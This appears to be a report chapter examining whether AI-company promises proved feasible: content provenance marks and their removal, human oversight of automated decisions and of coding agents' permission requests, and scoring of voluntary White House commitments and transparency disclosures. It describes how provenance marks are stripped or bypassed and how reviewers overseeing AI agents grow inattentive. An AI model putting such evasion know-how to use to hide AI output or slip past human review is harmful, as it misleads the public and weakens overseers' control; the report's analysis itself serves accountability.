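Content Credentials are signed information about a file's origin, attached under an open standard called C2PA. The standard is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

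*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, a manifest. When a generator makes an image, it writes a list of statements, such as which tool made the image and whether AI was involved. It ties the list to the image with a hash and signs the result with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner. Anyone can then check that the image still matches its hash and that the signature comes from a trusted organisation.

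The same standard works for real photographs. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, and Adobe's editing programs can add a signed record of changes.

The signature makes a false manifest hard to produce, but it doesn't stop people from deleting a genuine one. A screenshot copies the visible picture into a new file without the manifest. Re-encoding a file or uploading it to most websites also removes the manifest. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence that a picture is real.

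Watermarks and Content Credentials fail in different circumstances, which is the main reason for using both. OpenAI reports that a watermark may survive a screenshot or a light crop, but heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable. A comparison of detectors by the broadcasters' association EBU (2026) gives two examples of failed detection. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, and the EBU found that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen displaying a Google AI image.

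Someone could take such a photo with a camera that signs its pictures. The fake would then have no readable watermark but would have genuine credentials correctly stating that it came from a camera. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says C2PA offers "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

### How many generators add a mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rules applied. They made at least two pictures with each system, usually one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the metadata (descriptive information stored in the file), ran the available watermark detectors and read each system's documentation.

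They found machine-readable marking in 19 systems, or 38%. Only four systems, or 8%, automatically put a visible label on deepfakes. Five more had labels that users could switch off or avoid by paying.

The paper calls the marking in the 38% "adequate", which is generous because five of those 19 systems marked only some of their images and six relied entirely on metadata, which the paper describes as easy to remove. But the researchers could have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed, so the true share of systems with some kind of mark may have been higher.

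Marking was common among companies that ran their own models. Eight of the ten in the sample did it, including OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Midjourney. Of the ten systems hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, only two did, and one of those did so inconsistently.

### Why open-weight models limit coverage

When OpenAI generates an image on its own servers, the file is already marked when the user receives it. With an open-weight model, the user runs the software and can change it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make popular open-weight image models, add watermarks with a freely available program. The 2025 survey often found no such watermark in images from other companies' systems that used these models. Developers of such systems can leave out the marking step, so they don't need to defeat the watermark.

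Developers can make marks harder to remove by training the model itself to produce marked images. A user would then have to alter the model's parameters or process each image, which takes more skill than deleting a line of code. This would probably increase the number of marked images from people who have no interest in hiding anything. It would not stop a determined forger, who can retrain the model or keep using an older one already on their computer.

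Credentials on real photographs avoid part of this problem, since a news organisation can sign its own pictures whatever forgers do. But they help only when the organisation or camera signs the picture, and most existing photographs have no credentials.

### What a chain of partial successes leaves

Suppose that 38% of AI images carry a mark, that half of those marks survive sharing, and that platforms read half of the survivors. The share of AI images that platforms could label because of a mark would be

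0.38 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.095

or just under 10%. This is only an illustration. Both halves are invented, and the 38% counts systems, not images. A few large companies may produce most of the world's AI images. If marked systems produced 80% of them, the same two losses would leave 20%. Even then, improving the generators could not raise the result above 25% unless sharing and reading improved too.

### What platforms do with the marks

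Audits have since replaced some of these guesses with measurements. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025 and repeated the exercise in early 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) then uploaded the output of ten popular generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

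| Audit | What the testers posted | Share the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, 2025 | 516 posts from various AI tools | 33% |
| Indicator, 2026 | Over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Files with standard provenance signals | 61% |

The audits used different files and platforms, so the table does not show a steady trend. Indicator found progress between its own two tests on every platform except Instagram. The 61% is also much better than the 25% in the invented example, where a mark also had to survive and be read. But the testers controlled what they uploaded, while ordinary users often post screenshots or copies that have passed through several apps.

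Some failures began with the generator. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI website, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard. These failures were avoidable. In the same audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

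Platforms also don't always show or preserve the marks. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip the signals after upload. The original post may still have a label, but a copy of the picture downloaded from it and posted elsewhere is harder to identify.

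The results were worse for the content that matters most, posts on sensitive subjects that EU law treats as a risk to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 500 such public posts. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified had a platform label, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The study's definition of a deepfake can include fakes made without AI, such as video-game footage, which no AI mark would reveal. The 33% therefore measures how well platforms protect viewers more than how well the marks work.

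### Whether people understand the label

Labels can also mislead. Some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content. Others found that labels can make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, and can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. Labelling only some AI content can therefore do harm, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

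People are also unsure what the labels mean. An "AI" label might mean that a model generated the whole picture or that someone used AI to remove a stranger from a holiday photo. The EU has published a free icon for deepfakes with variants for "generated" and "modified", but DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that organisations may use the plain "AI" version.

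Many platforms also ask uploaders to declare AI content, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes. Some studies found that labelled posts get less engagement, so uploaders who earn money from attention have a reason not to declare AI content.

### Detectors that the public can use

A viewer who sees no label can try a detector. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed Google's and Meta's image detectors as restricted. By September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok all offered one to the public, according to the EBU. Google's is built into its Gemini chatbot, so a user can upload a picture and ask whether AI made it.

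In 2026, OpenAI opened a verification page that checks images, audio and PDFs for Content Credentials and for SynthID, Google's watermark, which OpenAI adopted for images and audio. The two checks are separate, so one can find a mark when the other doesn't. Developers can run them automatically through a free service with usage limits.

A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. It does not show how much the tool changed, who made the file or whether the scene is real. A genuine photograph that someone retouched with ChatGPT could also give a positive result. A negative result is much less informative, because the file could come from another company's tool, predate the marks or have lost them.

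Not every company had a detector when the law began to require one. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own company, even though detecting a company's own unlabelled images is the easiest version of the task. The test came soon after the deadline, so some companies may have caught up since.

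Companies are only beginning to detect each other's AI-generated content. Content Credentials are a shared standard, and Gemini now reads both these and SynthID watermarks. Google and OpenAI also use the same watermark technology. But OpenAI designed its detection page to identify only OpenAI content, and the EBU described Google's, Meta's and TikTok's detectors as similarly limited, so a journalist with a suspicious picture must usually try each company's tool in turn.

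### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output so that it can be detected as artificial. The marks must be dependable, survive editing and work with other companies' systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the current state of the technology. A company therefore does not break the law just because a skilled person can remove its mark. The difficult cases will be those where a company could have made its mark sturdier at a reasonable cost.

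The EU relies on a voluntary code for the details. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in June after consulting industry, researchers and civil society. It states that "no single marking technique suffices" for most content that people can share online, so companies that sign it must normally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on images, audio and video. By IPTC's reading (IPTC, 2026), C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

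Signatories must also offer free detectors, preserve the metadata of files that their AI systems edit, and forbid users from deliberately removing it. Instead of forbidding removal, developers of open-source systems need only tell users that leaving the marks in place is good practice. Companies that run social media platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve the metadata. The code is therefore strictest about adding marks and much weaker about keeping them when files are shared, which is when many disappear.

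The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney, Stability AI and Elon Musk's xAI were not listed for that section. They still have to obey the Act, but must show by other means that their marking is good enough.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Content made available before August needs no mark (European Commission, *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026).

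On the day of the December deadline, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reported that common EU standards for marking and detailed rules for making detectors work together were still in preparation. The code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detectors work together. They can automatically send each query to the right company's detector, or put a public sign in the content that tells people which detector to use.

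California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers with at least a million monthly users to offer a public detector and machine-readable disclosure. Unlike the EU code, which companies can choose whether to sign, the Act is mandatory.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put a marker in the file's metadata and, in many cases, to add a visible label. Platforms must check uploaded files for that marker and tell viewers when they find it. These rules cover more of the steps between generating a file and viewing it than Article 50(2) does, but a file is still hard to identify if someone has deleted its metadata.

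### How far marking can reach

If universal marking means that anyone can recognise every AI-made picture, recording or video, it is impossible. People already have open-weight models that they can run without adding a mark, and no rule can add one to the files they have already made. Better watermarks would not change this, because the people running these models control the software.

The companies' 2023 promise was narrower, and most of it was feasible. A company can mark what its own systems produce and give the public a tool that recognises those files if they have been edited little or not at all. This works under test conditions and in widely used products from Google and OpenAI. Platforms are less reliable at turning the marks into labels, and in the best recent test they failed to label 39% of the marked files. Many of those failures are avoidable, because some platforms labelled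 every file from OpenAI's tools while others did not.

Outsiders can check this promise more easily than any made in 2018. Anyone can generate a picture, upload it to a platform or detector and see what happens, as Indicator did without the companies' help. They can rely on a detected mark much more than on a missing one, and for most watermarks they have to guess which company's detector to try.

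## Keeping a human in control of automated decisions

Explanations, bias tests and logs help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them. Google promised in 2018 that its AI technologies would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", and that people would have appropriate opportunities to appeal. It did not say who would be in control, when, or what they could do.

### Three ways to put a person in charge

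A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system and step in when something goes wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Each arrangement makes different demands:

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time they need | Power they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The facts of the case, and not just the system's recommendation | Enough to judge every case | To refuse without being penalised for it |
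| Watching and intervening | What normal operation looks like and which signs mean trouble | Enough to notice and act before the harm occurs | To interrupt or stop the system |
| Reviewing afterwards | What the system decided, on what information, and what happened next | Days or weeks, if the harm can still be undone | To reverse decisions and change the system |

A loan officer who has one minute per application can approve it without having time to check the accounts behind it. An automated system can block a payment card too quickly for anyone to intervene, although a reviewer can unblock the card the next day. Later review is of little use when the decision was to operate on a patient.

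Google's word "direction" also covers limits that people set in advance, such as a cap on the size of loans a model can approve. These limits don't depend on anyone paying attention when the decision is made.

### What happens when people check a machine's advice

Many governments rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

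Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An organisation can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Giving that employee real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at telling when the software is wrong.

Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts make both kinds. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise failed to override most of the wrong advice they received.

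People also reject good advice. American judges often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which leads to more detention. Several studies found that judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their software's errors. He does not want governments to leave decisions to software alone. He worries mainly that a nominal overseer makes a bad system look safe and then takes the blame when it fails. He proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

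### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / typical spread of scores

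Teams of people and AI systems did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An effect size (g) of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

| Type of experiment | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
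| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people only 55%. Together they reached 69%, so adding human judgement made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

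Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The AI systems in these experiments are old, and today's models outperform people on many more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a human reviewer will now lower accuracy more often than it did then. But a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still prevent a system's worst mistakes, and these experiments did not measure that separately.

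Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the human and the AI the parts of a task each does best, instead of having both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. In those three, the teams did slightly better than either the human or the AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

### A reviewer with 500 decisions a day

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 automated decisions a day, of which 1% are wrong. That makes five wrong decisions and 495 correct ones. If the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns a share f of the correct ones, the number of errors left is

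5(1 − c) + 495f

The table shows this for some invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Clicks through | 10% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Tired | 40% | 0.2% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Attentive | 80% | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 90% | 3% | 0.5 | 14.9 | 15.4 |

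The reviewer who approves every decision corrects no errors. The distrustful reviewer catches the most mistakes but triples the total number of errors by overturning correct decisions. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so review reduces total errors only if f, the share of correct decisions overturned, is less than c/99, where c is the share of wrong decisions caught. Even the attentive reviewer would add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than about one in 124 correct decisions.

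That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing a wrong decision does 20 times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the total harm is 100 units with no reviewer, 21 with the attentive reviewer and 25 with the distrustful one. An overcautious reviewer therefore makes sense for decisions about dangerous drugs but not for spam filtering.

Careful review also takes time. One person reviewing 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would require more than ten full-time reviewers. When a company promises human approval, the most important figure to disclose is how many cases each reviewer handles.

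### Approving what software agents do

Programmers now face this problem when they supervise AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. A perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99% of decisions. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, which means many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether.

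Anthropic also tested how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, the reviewer who faces five wrong decisions a day would catch one about every four days.

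The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands, so the study gives c but not f. Still, the testers' lack of a personal stake was the same throughout, so it can hardly explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

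When Claude instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste. But plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user understands. Asking for approval at a few important points may therefore preserve more control than asking at every step. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

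### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
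- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements cover much of what Green found in policies on "meaningful" oversight, and they have the same weakness. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias without making them better at resisting it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and no limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle. Standards could set both before the postponed duties take effect.

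The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the EU or a member state can waive this for police, border and asylum work if it considers the rule disproportionate. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of false matches, only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph and the same high similarity score will tend to make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

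### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2026 Utah began letting AI systems prescribe medicines under agreements that temporarily waive some state rules. Human review starts strict and loosens in stages.

Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

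The design also limits the harm from anything a physician misses. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars Nolla from limiting its liability for harm caused by the system's output.

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. A system that is wrong for 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. Even after 600 patients without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. That rate may be acceptable for prescribing acne creams, but not for prescribing drugs when a mistake can kill.

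Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Automation bias could have raised that figure if the clinicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view.

Utah's older pilot is riskier. Since January, the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and blood pressure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then handles requests on its own and calls a clinician when its own rules require it.

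Progress was slower than the plan might suggest. About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nonalgorithmic reports, using data that journalists obtained, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals they checked, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number checked.

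The system may also lack information that its rules need. Some of the medicines require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic cites a JAMA Internal Medicine article in which researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions note that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results. They add that a rule cannot refer a case to a doctor based on data the system never receives.

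The people with medical expertise also lacked authority over the programme. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Eleven of its members called for a halt but could not order one.

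### How much control is feasible

Read strictly, a promise of human control means that a person has real control of every automated decision, as SAP implied to its customers in 2018. A person can't approve each decision in advance when a system acts faster than anyone can read. With slower systems, a company can have a person sign off on every decision, but evidence from courts, police forces and programmers shows that a signature often doesn't mean that anyone checked. No one has proved that reliable review is impossible.

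The weak reading requires a company to give particular people enough information, time and authority to stop a useful share of the errors. This works in tests, mainly when the reviewers are better at the task than the system. The evidence from deployed products is weaker. Claude Code's permission requests let users refuse, but frequent requests made them less attentive. Utah's pilots have a more promising design but are too new to show whether weekly samples catch enough errors. Google's pledge of "appropriate" control allows all of these arrangements, including the ones that work badly.

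Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a reviewer exists, as with Utah's published agreements, but they rarely learn how many errors the reviewer catches. A company could measure this by planting known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, and then publish the results, though Article 14 does not require it to do so.

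## Promises that were feasible and unevenly kept

Many of the measures that AI companies promised needed no new technique, just as planting errors to test human reviewers needs none. These measures included publishing documents, paying outsiders who find faults, staying out of certain markets and setting aside computing power for safety research. Companies have no technical excuse for failing to publish a document, but they do have one for making little use of differentially private training, which makes models worse.

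### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is specific in some places and very vague in others. It requires companies to limit access to a model's weights (its parameters) to staff whose jobs require it, but has them "commit generally" to protecting children. Commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than the company's best at the time.

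*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three cover red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out what harm it could do. One is for red-teaming by the company's own staff, one is for red-teaming by outsiders, and one is for tests that cover every risk the White House listed. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

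The average score was 53% (52% in the abstract of the final version by Wang and colleagues). OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple came last with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks or provenance for audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
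| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

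Weight security had the worst result. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, yet 11 companies scored zero, and the other five together earned 8 of the 48 points available to all 16. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23%, but that includes full marks for Palantir, which they list elsewhere as scoring zero.

### What a zero means

A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without disclosing it. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves.

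Some of the zeros probably do reflect silence rather than inaction. In January 2025 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, collected statements from the companies about their progress. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a list that included red-teaming and watermarks. Google, which had scored zero for storing its model weights securely, replied that it trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. This reply is too general to be more than weak evidence of secure storage.

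Later evidence is stronger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly scoring of how much AI developers tell the public, found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Some did so in response to the index. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, disclosed enough to earn the index's point for this. The earlier lack of disclosure was therefore mostly avoidable.

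The White House scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of the scores, partly because the commitments are vague. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

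### Commitments that companies kept

OpenAI and Anthropic received full marks for red-teaming, and they and Microsoft received full marks for rewarding outsiders who report faults. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. These commitments were clearly feasible, at least for companies with a lot of money.

Eight companies scored zero on rewards for finding faults. They are unlikely to have offered such rewards without disclosing them, because a company has to advertise a bounty to get people to look for faults.

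Some companies complied only weakly. In July 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the newsletter Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). But the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The White House text allows this because a company can comply by adding its AI systems to an existing bounty programme for software bugs.

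The text also does not specify how long red-teaming should take. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

It is hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. A company that would have tested its models anyway can keep a promise to test them without doing anything differently.

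### Documentation

Documentation is the clearest example of a promise that needed no new science. In papers first circulated in 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. A model card states what a model is for, how well it performed in tests (including on different groups of people) and where nobody should use it. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how and why. A lender could write a model card for its credit model and a datasheet for the data behind it in a few days, since its staff already know most of the answers.

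In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers of leading models published tests of what their models can do. Only four published risk tests when they released their models, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic model information, such as size and design, although many of these companies publish a model card or technical report.

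The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 companies could submit reports with information they had never published, which accounted for much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

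The test was equally hard for every company, so its added difficulty cannot fully explain why some scores fell much more than others. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five and Google six, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's decision not to submit a report in 2025 may have contributed to its fall, but Anthropic did not submit one either and lost only five points, while Meta did submit one and lost 29. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

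IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Nearly complete disclosure is therefore feasible, though it may be easier for IBM than for its rivals. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more has more secrets to protect, and copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their data. Those pressures do not explain why close competitors differ. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, as well as information that OpenAI withheld.

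Companies have also released important models before the documents were ready, or without them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report. Google was significantly late with both documents for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company was honouring its public commitments. A late report is much less useful because people are already using the model by the time outsiders can read about its risks.

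The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 index, and seven agreed to prepare a report, down from 14 the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

A promise not to do something is even easier to keep, since the company only has to turn down the work. Google's 2018 principles listed applications of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google published the list after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

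Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

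None of these reasons is technical. Google had been able to refuse weapons work for almost seven years, and it changed its mind about whether it should. Someone who thinks democracies need better weapons may consider the new policy more responsible than the old one. Google announced the change openly, and it had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. But the people who relied on the pledge, including employees who had protested, had no way to hold Google to it.

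### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

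In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. All six spoke anonymously, but Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed. Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

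OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That summer, senators asked the company what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to AI safety research, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office posted. According to the broadcaster NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would continue to keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

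A promise about "safety efforts" differs from the original one because the term can include routine work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, as well as research on controlling superintelligent systems. The original wording was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise under the most permissive reading.

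The promise has also become easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have to devote 20 units to safety work over four years, or five a year. If its supply had since grown tenfold, five units would be 0.5% of what it now has, and a shortage of chips would not prevent it from meeting the commitment. Outsiders cannot check either version of the promise because they would need to know how much computing power OpenAI has and what it counts as safety work.

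### Why companies let feasible promises slip

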